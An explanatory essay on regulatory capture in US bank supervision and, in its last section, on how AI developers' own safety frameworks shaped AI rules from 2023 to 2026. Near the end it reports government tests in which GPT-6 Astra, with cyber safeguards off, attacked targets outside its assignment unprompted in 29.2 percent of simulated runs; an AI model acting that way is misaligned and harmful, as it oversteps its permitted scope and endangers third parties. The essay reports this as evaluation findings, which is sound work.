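The most detailed study of individual decisions, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later joined private law firms. A lawyer hoping for such a job might seek smaller damages, avoid referring a case to criminal prosecutors, or decide not to charge the chief executive.

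On average, the lawyers who left for law firms were no softer on any of these measures, and they won larger damages in cases that involved damages. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher still, apparently because such firms prefer to hire tough enforcers. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile in how often a firm defended clients against the SEC was associated with 28 percent higher damages and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charging the chief executive.

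The published version, *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, reports exceptions, with some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defending firm employed more former SEC lawyers. An SEC lawyer might go easier on former colleagues out of friendship or in the hope of a job, and the data are not enough to distinguish these motives.

deHaan and colleagues also checked the other direction, which bears more directly on Kwak's theory. In a smaller set of 195 observations, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms got much the same results as everyone else. If a previous job left a lasting sympathy, it did not show here. But a defense lawyer is not a banker, and the study begins after the SEC has decided to sue. The SEC does not release data on people it investigated and let go, so a sympathetic lawyer's most important favor would be invisible.

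The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, made a similar complaint. Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement who joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, had defended the revolving door by citing a study of SEC lawyers' careers. POGO replied in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that this kind of counting may miss the revolving door's subtler effects. That is true, but those effects could also be too small to matter.

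Other evidence makes connections look more valuable. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a study of companies whose filings SEC staff had questioned. Companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32 percent lower odds of having to amend their filings than companies that used other lawyers. The effect came from lawyers who had recently left the agency.

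Recent leavers still have friends at the SEC, as Kwak would expect, but they also know what the current staff will accept and can write a better answer without anyone doing them a favor. Even so, this study comes closer to testing cultural capture than the studies of leniency before a job move, because the SEC staff answering the letters had no obvious job to gain.

Brezis and Cariolle's study of the 20 biggest diversified banks in the United States suggests that material interest may also matter. The top five were more likely than the others to hire regulators with a large stock of "bureaucratic capital", their term for the influence and knowledge an official builds up in government. The biggest banks can pay for the most useful people. These hires do not prove that the regulators were lenient in office, although the prospect of such a job could affect how an official behaves.

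Later research has mostly divided the question into parts. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the work on SEC staff inconclusive. An article summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door is several practices with different effects. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang looked beyond finance, at 1,338 top officials from 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. They compared the officials' moves between government and business with their later careers and their conduct as regulators. These correlations cannot establish that the moves caused the conduct, since presidents may pick people with business experience for agencies that are already changing course.

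### The same bank, two examiners

Comparing regulators is difficult because banks choose their charters. If banks under one agency get better ratings, the agency may be lenient, or safer banks may prefer it. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013) by using a rule that grew out of a 1994 law. To save paperwork, state and federal examiners took turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and the banks could not choose whose turn it was.

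They used CAMELS ratings from 1996 to 2010 and estimated, in simplified form:

**Rating = bank effect + quarter effect + β × federal examiner + error**

The bank effect removes permanent differences between banks, such as cautious management. The quarter effect removes changes that hit every bank at once, such as a recession. The federal term is 1 when a federal agency examined the bank and 0 when the state did, so β is the average difference between federal and state ratings of the same bank. A higher CAMELS rating is worse, so a positive β means the federal examiners were tougher.

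Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly undid this by raising ratings more often. The gap was largest for the management grade, where examiners have the most room for judgment. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, which suggests that the ratings changed how banks behaved.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked why some states were more lenient than others. Local unemployment mattered most, but states with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. They found no support for what they call the corruption hypothesis, which includes the revolving door. The results therefore favor scarce resources and concern for the local economy as explanations, over regulators trading leniency for industry jobs.

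That concern could have come from either politics or culture. A state examiner who spares a bank because its failure would hurt the town may be doing what voters want, or may have come to see the town's interests as its bankers do. Agarwal and colleagues measured unemployment but not examiners' friendships with bankers, so they cannot separate the two explanations. An earlier draft, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), attributed some of the gap to "regulatory capture by industry constituents". The later paper's emphasis on the local economy may partly be a new name for the same behavior.

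*Inconsistent Regulators* also found more bank failures in states with lenient supervisors, but a bad local economy could cause both. The published version says more cautiously that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective. A bigger limit for the history of 2008 is that the study leaves out the giant banks with resident examiners, where Kwak's mechanisms should be strongest. Only banks rated 1 or 2 alternated between examiners, and the Federal Reserve's part of the arrangement excluded banks with $10 billion or more in assets.

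### Supervisors who say "we"

Veltrop and de Haan tried to measure sympathy directly. They anonymously surveyed supervisors at the two Dutch financial regulators, the central bank and the markets authority. About half of Dutch supervisors had come from the industry. The survey asked how much they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and whether they said "we" or "they" when talking about the sector.

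Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it more, as Kwak would predict, but the correlation was only 0.17, so time in finance accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in identification. Supervisors who identified more with the industry also reported doing their jobs less well, but this link disappeared among those who identified strongly with being a supervisor.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing the identity part of cultural capture, and the result favors the theory, but the measure of performance was weak. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan asked supervisors to guess how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The guesses had a correlation of only 0.17 with the formal evaluations that supervisors reported. Such statements also don't directly measure leniency, since a supervisor can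 complete every duty and still be too kind to banks, or be a harsh examiner who files reports late. Finally, supervisors who are unhappy in their work may miss their old industry and also rate themselves badly, which would produce the same result without any leniency.

Another finding suggests that regulators' past work shapes whom they identify with. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It* reports research in which regulators' favoritism toward a former employer faded over time. Loyalty explains this better than ambition does, since a regulator hoping to return to the old firm would have no reason to become less helpful. The finding also implies that the damage from hiring an industry expert may be temporary.

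The other is about people the SEC does not hire. Plaintiffs' lawyers sue companies on behalf of shareholders, so their work resembles the SEC's own. Yet an article in ProMarket found that none of the SEC enforcement division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had worked for plaintiffs' firms. None of the enforcement lawyers the writer identified in 2015 had left to do traditional plaintiffs' work. The writer suggests cultural capture as the explanation, and it is odd that staff so rarely move to plaintiffs' firms when they move so freely to the defense firms that oppose them. Defense firms may simply have more jobs and more predictable pay. Even if snobbery toward plaintiffs' lawyers is the reason, the pattern does not show that SEC lawyers went easier on defendants.

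### Did banks shade their models?

Hellwig had suspected in 1996 that banks would design models to keep their required capital low. If he was right, supervisors who trusted those models were accepting a bias in the banks' favor, not just sharing an honest error. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested his suspicion with German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). When Germany adopted Basel II in 2007, banks moved their loan portfolios one at a time to internal models, so the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under the fixed rules.

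The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that loan officers knew about risks that the reported estimates left out.

Matthew Plosser and João Santos found something similar in the United States, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014). They studied large loans that several banks had made together to the same company. Each bank estimated the chance that the company would default, so the right answer was the same for all of them. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, and across a portfolio the difference could reach one percentage point.

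In the earlier example of the Basel II mortgage formula, raising the chance of default by one percentage point, from 1 to 2 percent, raises the capital required by more than half, from $2.00 to about $3.13 per $100. Plosser and Santos studied business loans, which have a different formula, but banks have the same temptation to report a lower chance of default.

Both studies suggest that the banks acted from material interest, because a shared mistake would not grow just when a bank was short of capital, or disappear when the bank set its interest rates. Neither study shows why supervisors accepted the figures. They may have trusted the banks, lacked the staff to check, or judged some shading tolerable. Because both studies come from the years after Basel II, they don't prove that American banks had manipulated their trading models before 2008, though they do confirm that Hellwig's fear was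 reasonable.

### Bankers' own houses

If bankers shaded their models, they might also have known that the housing boom would end. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested whether they knew by looking at what bankers did with their own money. They used property records to compare the homes of 400 mid-level managers in securitization with those of equal numbers of lawyers outside real estate and of financial analysts who covered other industries.

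Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold their homes near the peak, moved somewhere smaller, or at least put off buying. As a group, the managers did none of these things. Some increased their exposure by buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one during the boom. Their housing decisions were no better than those of the comparison groups, and in some respects worse.

This is the best evidence for shared error, because these managers had strong reasons to get the decisions right. It fits Friedman and Kraus's view that bankers thought they were being safe, and it makes deliberate deception about house prices unlikely, at least among this group. It does not conflict with the studies of models, because a bank can understate the risk of a company loan to save capital while its mortgage staff sincerely expect house prices to rise. Bonuses may also have encouraged that belief,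 since people readily accept views they profit from.

The study also does not rule out cultural capture. Regulators could have picked up a sincere belief from sincere bankers, or both groups could have formed it after decades of rising house prices. The bankers' home purchases would look the same in either case. Cheng, Raina and Xiong did not examine regulators' home purchases or study chief executives, who knew more about their firms and had more influence over the officials supervising them.

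## 2009 to 2026: attempts to keep bank supervisors independent

After the crisis, Congress and the agencies could not wait for researchers to agree on an explanation, so they tried several remedies at once. They changed the agencies' mandates, gave supervisors their own models, and tried to hire examiners who would argue with banks and with their own bosses.

### Mandates, fees and jobs

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which abolished the OTS and moved supervision of federal thrifts to the OCC. A mortgage lender could no longer avoid the OCC by choosing a thrift charter. But the OCC, like the OTS, is funded by fees from the institutions it supervises. It had many large banks, though, and depended less on any one of them than the OTS had on Washington Mutual.

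The same law created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to protect borrowers. If Kwak is right about professional identity, the bureau's staff should be less receptive than the OCC's to a bank's complaints about cost. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't depend on bank fees or an annual vote in Congress. This protects it from banks better than from politicians, because Congress can still change the maximum it can draw, and cut that maximum by almost half in 2025.

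A 2005 rule on the revolving door makes a bank's senior examiner wait a year before taking a job at that bank. Kwak would also lengthen the period in which former officials may not lobby their old agency. This fits the evidence fairly well, because the people who seemed to get better results from the SEC had left it recently. A very long ban, however, could deter recruits who know the industry. Kwak also thought that prosecuting bankers, where the facts justified it, would reduce the industry's prestige. That could only be a side benefit, because prosecutors should not choose cases for their effect on an industry's image.

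### How a supervisory stress test works

Stress tests act on supervisors' ideas of risk. In a supervisory stress test, the Fed uses its own models to estimate what a severe recession would do to each large bank. It first did this in 2009, with 19 banking groups, and Dodd-Frank made the test a regular duty. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks in 2026. The test has five steps:

1. The Fed writes a scenario. In 2026 unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by about 30 percent and commercial property prices by 39 percent.
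2. The banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans, securities and income.
3. The Fed's models estimate each bank's losses and income over about two years.
4. The Fed adds the income to the bank's capital, subtracts the losses, and finds the lowest point of the capital ratio, which is capital as a share of risk-weighted assets.
5. The fall in the ratio sets the bank's stress capital buffer, which it holds on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5 percent. The buffer is never less than 2.5 percent.

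Suppose a bank has $1,000 of risk-weighted assets. The Fed's model and a more hopeful one might give these results, ignoring dividends:

| | Fed's model | More hopeful model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capital at the start | $120 | $120 |
| Income before losses | $45 | $45 |
| Losses | $85 | $65 |
| Capital at the lowest point | $80 | $100 |
| Fall in the capital ratio | 4 points | 2 points |
| Buffer | $40 | $25 |

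If the bank could use the optimistic model, it would need $15 less capital. Plosser and Santos found that banks short of capital did use optimistic estimates of this kind. With the Fed's model, the bank gains nothing by being optimistic, and supervisors can compare all the banks on the same terms. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) estimated that the 32 banks would lose more than $708 billion on loans, including roughly $200 billion on credit cards. It estimated that their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points and that they would all stay above the minimum.

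The Fed still depends on banks for the data, so if a mortgage file overstates the borrower's income, the Fed's model will underestimate the risk too. The Fed can also test only for scenarios it can imagine. A test in 2005 might have been very mild, because some of the Fed's own economists were then playing down the danger of falling house prices.

### Secrecy, errors and a single model

Until 2025 the Fed described its stress test models only in general terms, so banks could not work out exactly why their capital requirements had changed. According to Hintze (2026), the biggest banks had long wanted to see the models, and so had Randal Quarles, the Fed's head of supervision from 2017 to 2021. In December 2024 industry groups sued the Fed. They argued, in a statement quoted in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, that the secrecy broke the law on how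 agencies make rules, and that flawed models had made capital requirements needlessly volatile and credit more expensive.

They had a good legal point, since a model that determines how much capital a bank must hold works much like a rule. Secrecy also hides errors, and one wrong assumption can affect all 32 banks. But GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports critics' fear that banks would game a published model. If the model underestimated losses on one kind of loan, banks could all buy more of it, recreating the crowding that Daníelsson and colleagues had warned about. A single model for every bank creates some of this risk even when it is secret, because banks can learn from past results.

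In October 2025 the Fed voted 6–1 to seek comment on publishing its stress test models, and also asked for comment on its 2026 scenarios. It then froze banks' capital buffers until 2027, so the June 2026 test results did not change their capital requirements. It adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, again by 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models.

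From 2028 the Fed will base each bank's capital buffer on the average of its last two stress tests. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 points in one test, 5 in the next and 3 in the third, its buffer will be 4 percent after both the second and third tests, instead of 5 percent and then 3. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings without materially changing the total capital that banks need (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). But a sudden rise in a bank's risk will have only half its effect on the buffer in the first year. Governor Michael Barr, who voted against the final rule, said it would significantly weaken the test.

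The annual comments on scenarios give the industry another way to influence supervisors. A scenario is a judgment about what could go wrong, and supervisors ought to make that judgment independently. There is little sign of harm so far, since the Fed's final scenarios for 2026 were substantially similar to those it had proposed.

### Limits that a bank's model cannot lower

Regulators also strengthened two cruder limits. Basel III, the international agreement that followed the crisis, added a leverage ratio like the one American commercial banks already had. The other is a floor under the capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models. Suppose a bank calculates with its own model that $100 of mortgages needs $2 of capital, while the standard calculation gives $4. The Basel Committee agreed in 2017 on a floor of 72.5 percent of the standard figure, which would make the bank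 hold $2.90. American law is stricter and makes a large bank meet the full $4.

These limits are hard to manipulate because they ignore most of what a bank knows about its risks, which is also the argument against them. In late 2025 the American agencies loosened the largest banks' extra leverage limit, which had discouraged them from holding even very safe Treasury bonds. The last part of Basel III was still unfinished in 2026. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chairman, told Congress in July that "the Basel endgame is not America's endgame" (ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Warsh* (2026)).

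### Rotation, comparison and dissent

The New York Fed also typically tries to move examiners to a different bank every few years. This should weaken their friendships with bank staff, though it also means losing some knowledge of the bank. But one New York Fed supervisor told Beim that capture can set in within weeks, and if so, a move after a few years comes rather late.

In a horizontal review, examiners study the same practice at several banks at once. An examiner who knows only one bank may assume its habits are normal, and comparing it with other banks corrects this. Comparison does not help when every bank makes the same mistake, as the SEC's experience with Bear Stearns showed.

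To address that problem, an agency needs people who question the whole industry. In 2011 the law professors Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz proposed "regulatory contrarians", officials attached to an agency but partly independent of it, who would study its work and publicly suggest changes. Kwak similarly suggested appointing devil's advocates, who would make colleagues justify their positions with evidence, and recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds. But an official whose job is to disagree is easy to ignore. Kwak's own example was Rajan's warning in 2005, which did not change the Fed's policy.

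Groups outside the agency could also balance the industry's influence. Kwak considered a public advocate, who would represent consumers in an agency's proceedings, and negotiated rulemaking, in which competing groups work out a proposed rule together. Tripartism, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1991, goes further by giving a nongovernmental organization full access to the regulatory process and the right to enforce the rules itself. Several organizations compete for this role, which should make it harder for the industry to capture them. Tripartism suits rulemaking better than bank examinations, because leaked findings could start a run on the bank and few consumer groups could afford the staff.

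Pagliari also suggests that courts, expert panels and other agencies scrutinize supervisors. But one agency can block another's scrutiny, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did to the FDIC at Washington Mutual.

Kwak was not very hopeful about any of this. He did not want to remove the human side of supervision, because good relationships also help regulators learn things, and he could not see how to stop people from wanting to get along with those they meet regularly.

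### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed tried Beim's advice to hire outspoken experts. In October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience in bank compliance, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. It fired her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. A 2014 ProPublica article, republished on PropertyCasualty360, described the recordings.

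In January 2012 Goldman agreed to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a few years. The deal reduced the capital Santander needed and earned Goldman a fee of about $40 million. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". The New York Fed's general counsel warned him not to claim powers the Fed did not have. Segarra found a clause that seemed to require the Fed's approval, but a Goldman executive said it was only for Goldman's benefit, and the team did not pursue it. One examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, although the law required Goldman to answer the Fed's questions.

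Segarra lost her job over the second dispute. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy that met the Fed's guidance. In April, specialists from other banks compared their findings and agreed with her, according to Segarra and another examiner who was there. Silva then learned that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts, and he asked her to say that the bank had the beginnings of a policy but had to improve it greatly. She refused, though she said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings, and Silva fired her a week later.

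The New York Fed said it had fired Segarra purely for her performance, and it "categorically" rejected the allegations about its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under, without ruling on whether she was right.

Segarra chose when to record, and she was in a dispute with her employer. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and she and Silva disagreed partly about wording. But two former bank examiners told ProPublica that the code of conduct fell short of the Fed's guidance. Her manager praised her work but advised her to sound less certain and to say "definitely" only when there was a consensus. The New York Fed had hired an outspoken expert, but her managers still expected her to defer to consensus, the habit Beim had told it to break.

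The recordings are weaker evidence that officials admired Goldman. Silva told his team how disappointed he had been in 2008, when Goldman's executives first balked at helping to save Lehman Brothers. On the Santander deal, he gave way to the Fed's lawyers. Segarra, the toughest of the examiners, had worked at Citigroup and Société Générale. The examiner who feared discouraging Goldman fits Kwak's theory better, because he wanted to protect a relationship that the Fed did not legally need.

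### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent loses about a fifth of its value if the market rate rises to 4 percent. By the time the bank failed, the unrecorded losses on its securities exceeded its capital, and 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured (ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*). On March 8, 2023, it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on securities it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

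Barr, who then ran the Fed's supervision, published a review that April. Supervisors had noticed many of the problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, compared with about 10 at other banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. In November 2022 supervisors planned to lower its rating for interest rate risk, but the bank failed before they did. Barr wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* points out that he also recalled Beim's warning about deference to banks in profitable times.

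Stress tests would probably not have caught the problem. The bank was not due to take one until 2024, and the Fed's hypothetical recessions usually include falling interest rates, as the 2026 scenario did. Falling rates make bonds more valuable.

Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, ordered a new review from a consulting firm, Starling. In September 2026, she announced its first findings, which were that supervisors knew or should have known about Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses by March 2022 and did not act decisively. The firm blamed confusion about who could make decisions and a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain (NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026)). In a second report, the firm found that staff had taken substantial action that failed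 to fix the problems (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026)). The two findings are compatible if the action was mostly more warnings.

The reviews disagree about Quarles's influence on supervision. A Senate Banking Committee (2026) letter cites Barr's review as confirming that Quarles's effort to change the culture of supervision had an effect. Starling found that neither a directive from Quarles nor the looser rules that followed a 2018 law had caused the delays. Bowman noted that Quarles had left his post in October 2021, before the weaknesses were most apparent, but a culture can outlast the person who encouraged it. Neither reviewer was fully detached. Barr had run supervision for the eight months before the failure, Quarles has done work for Starling, and Dudley sits on Starling's advisory board (American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges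 to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

Judging by both reviews, this looks more like the timidity Beim described than sympathy for the bank. The bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank, but bankers on those boards have no role in supervision. If examiners feared being wrong more than being late, the Fed needed to give them more reason to avoid delay. It now requires monthly reports on unresolved concerns to go directly to senior officials.

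### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Bowman, a former community banker and Kansas bank commissioner, took charge of supervision at the Fed in June 2025. That October she announced that its supervision staff in Washington would shrink from almost 500 to about 350 by the end of 2026, mainly through retirements and voluntary departures. She also told the staff to rely on examinations by a bank's main federal regulator, according to Finance News Network's *Federal Reserve to Shrink Supervision Division*. Early in 2026 the Fed began reviewing its outstanding warnings to banks, and planned to drop those that concerned procedures more than financial risk.

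Bowman argued in *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation* that supervisors had drifted toward "subjective, politicized, or tangential issues" and should concentrate on risks that could make a bank fail. The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank gives her argument some support, since supervisors issued many findings there without forcing the bank to deal with its exposure to interest rates. Fewer findings might have made that urgent problem harder to put off.

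Washington Mutual is the best historical argument against her approach. Its underwriting was poor for years while its borrowers were still paying. According to Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws*, a Fed memo reserves warnings for flaws with "a significant probability of higher-than-normal harm" to a bank's finances if the bank does not fix them in time. An examiner in 2005 would have struggled to show that Washington Mutual's flaws met that standard. Relying on another regulator's examinations is also risky when that regulator is lenient, as the FDIC learned.

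Banks' complaints now seem to carry more weight. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that supervisors sidelined some examiners or took them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. The claim comes from unnamed people, and some of the complaints may have been fair. But Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, warned that examiners would notice that people who push banks harder "get reprimanded, they don't get promoted". If so, examiners would have a career reason to be lenient even if they never wanted a job at a bank.

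Political choice explains much of these changes, since President Trump's officials had openly promised lighter regulation and Bowman is carrying that out. They are therefore not necessarily a result of capture. The industry also lobbied and sued for some of them, but that does not show that they will harm the public. Barr thinks they will, and warned in a June 2026 speech that the weaknesses might not be visible yet and would build up over several years (insider.gr's *Μπαρ (Fed): Η χαλάρωση εποπτείας των αμερικανικών τραπεζών αυξάνει τους κινδύνους*).

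In October 2026 Bowman announced that five regional leaders would oversee the supervision that the 12 Reserve Banks carry out. She said the existing committees had become "a source for plausible deniability" (The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*). Making one person responsible addresses the delays at Silicon Valley Bank and Beim's complaint that consensus watered down findings. It also gives a bank fewer people to win over. The examiners will stay where they are and keep supervising the same banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

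## 2023 to 2026: developers' definitions of risk enter AI rules

After 2008, bank supervisors built their own stress tests so that they no longer had to rely on banks' accounts of their own risks. The officials who began to regulate advanced AI in 2023 had no way of their own to measure risk. Developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, were already writing down which dangers they would test for, and later rules built on what they wrote.

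At each step, how much of the measuring stayed with the companies depends on who chose the risks, who set the level of danger that calls for action, who designed the tests, and who decides whether a model passed.

### The frameworks of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both are safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of them, called capability thresholds. For example, if a model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the developer promises stronger protection before releasing it. OpenAI's framework rated models from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously.

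The developers answered all four questions themselves, though METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had worked on the idea with Anthropic. No government had published thresholds they could use instead, and a company that wrote down its limits gave outsiders something to hold it to.

### Seoul, May 2024

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Samsung, made an international commitment to this practice at a summit in Seoul. According to a UK government press release, each would publish a framework defining when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies would take advice on the thresholds from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate".

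Under the Seoul commitments, a risk is intolerable when the company itself judges it to be, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields. The commitments did lead companies to write safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists those from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others, and more companies had signed the commitments by February 2025.

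The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* reports that 27 countries at the same summit agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own. Governments, rather than companies, could then have answered the second question. Fourteen months later, however, the European Union's detailed guidance still left companies to set the thresholds.

### The EU Code of Practice

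The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to those models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. It is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof that a developer has obeyed the Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the safety chapter over nine months, with comments from developers, civil society and other experts.

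The experts took the first question partly out of the developers' hands. Everyone who signs the chapter must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- humans losing the ability to direct or shut down a model;
- large, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, using a wider list that includes public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power, but they decide which of these are systemic risks for their own model.

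The developer still sets the thresholds. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. It has to justify the tiers, add a safety margin and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. METR has written a template for developers who want to follow the Code, with sample wording for a tier of cyberattack risk that would be unacceptable without adequate protection. METR notes that developers can customize this wording, which the Code does not prescribe.

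The developer also designs the tests, which must be at least state of the art. Twenty business days is long enough for most of them, according to the Code. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can go without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also go without them if the new model is about as safe as an older one, which may have been on sale before the Code existed, as long as there is no reasonable ground to think the older model's risks unacceptable.

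The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable and may proceed only if they are. Before release, it sends a report explaining its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

Letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable still constrains them, because they have to commit to their criteria in advance. A company that has already spent a billion dollars on a model is badly placed to decide, in the week of its release, how much danger is too much. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that criteria fixed beforehand make it harder for a company to change its mind just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same argument for the tiers.

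### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, contains the legislature's own definition of catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

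Beyond that definition, the law leaves the details to the developer. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing its own thresholds and assessments and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not set a minimum standard for any of these. It does require the developer to "write, implement, comply with" the framework, so a promise that was voluntary in 2023 now has legal force. Breaking it can cost up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

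In its findings, the legislature credited the major developers with establishing these frameworks as "an industry best practice", but said that not all of them report enough to protect the public. It therefore endorsed the industry's method while criticizing how companies used it.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 is much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The analysis also records that SB 53's author narrowed the bill further in response to opponents, removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. These concessions look like ordinary political bargaining. They are evidence that opponents influenced the legislature, but provide little evidence of whether officials had come to share the industry's view of risk.

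New York followed California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, replacing the 2025 text, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two states require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference is that New York creates an oversight office. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that this office can make rules. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's state-chartered banks.

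| | Who chose the risks | Who sets the thresholds | Who designs the tests | Who decides if a model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks of 2023 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Seoul, 2024 | Developer | Developer, with advice | Developer | Developer |
| EU Code, 2025 | Experts chose four; developer looks for others | Developer | Developer, usually with outside evaluators too | Developer, but the Commission can intervene |
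| SB 53, 2025 | Legislature | Legislature defines the harm; developer sets the capability thresholds | Developer | Developer |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Legislature | As in California | Developer | Developer, but a state office can make rules |

Governments have said which AI risks concern them, but have almost entirely left developers to decide how capable a model must be before it poses those risks.

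### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. The announcement is a good test of the four questions.

In 2023, OpenAI chose cyberattacks as a risk to track, and the EU Code's drafters later made the same choice. OpenAI also wrote the threshold for this risk. In the April 2025 version of its framework, a model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

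OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but has no rules to enforce, also tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reports that in 29.2 percent of simulated runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, by tampering with software those targets used. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent of runs. The institute published these results on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra.

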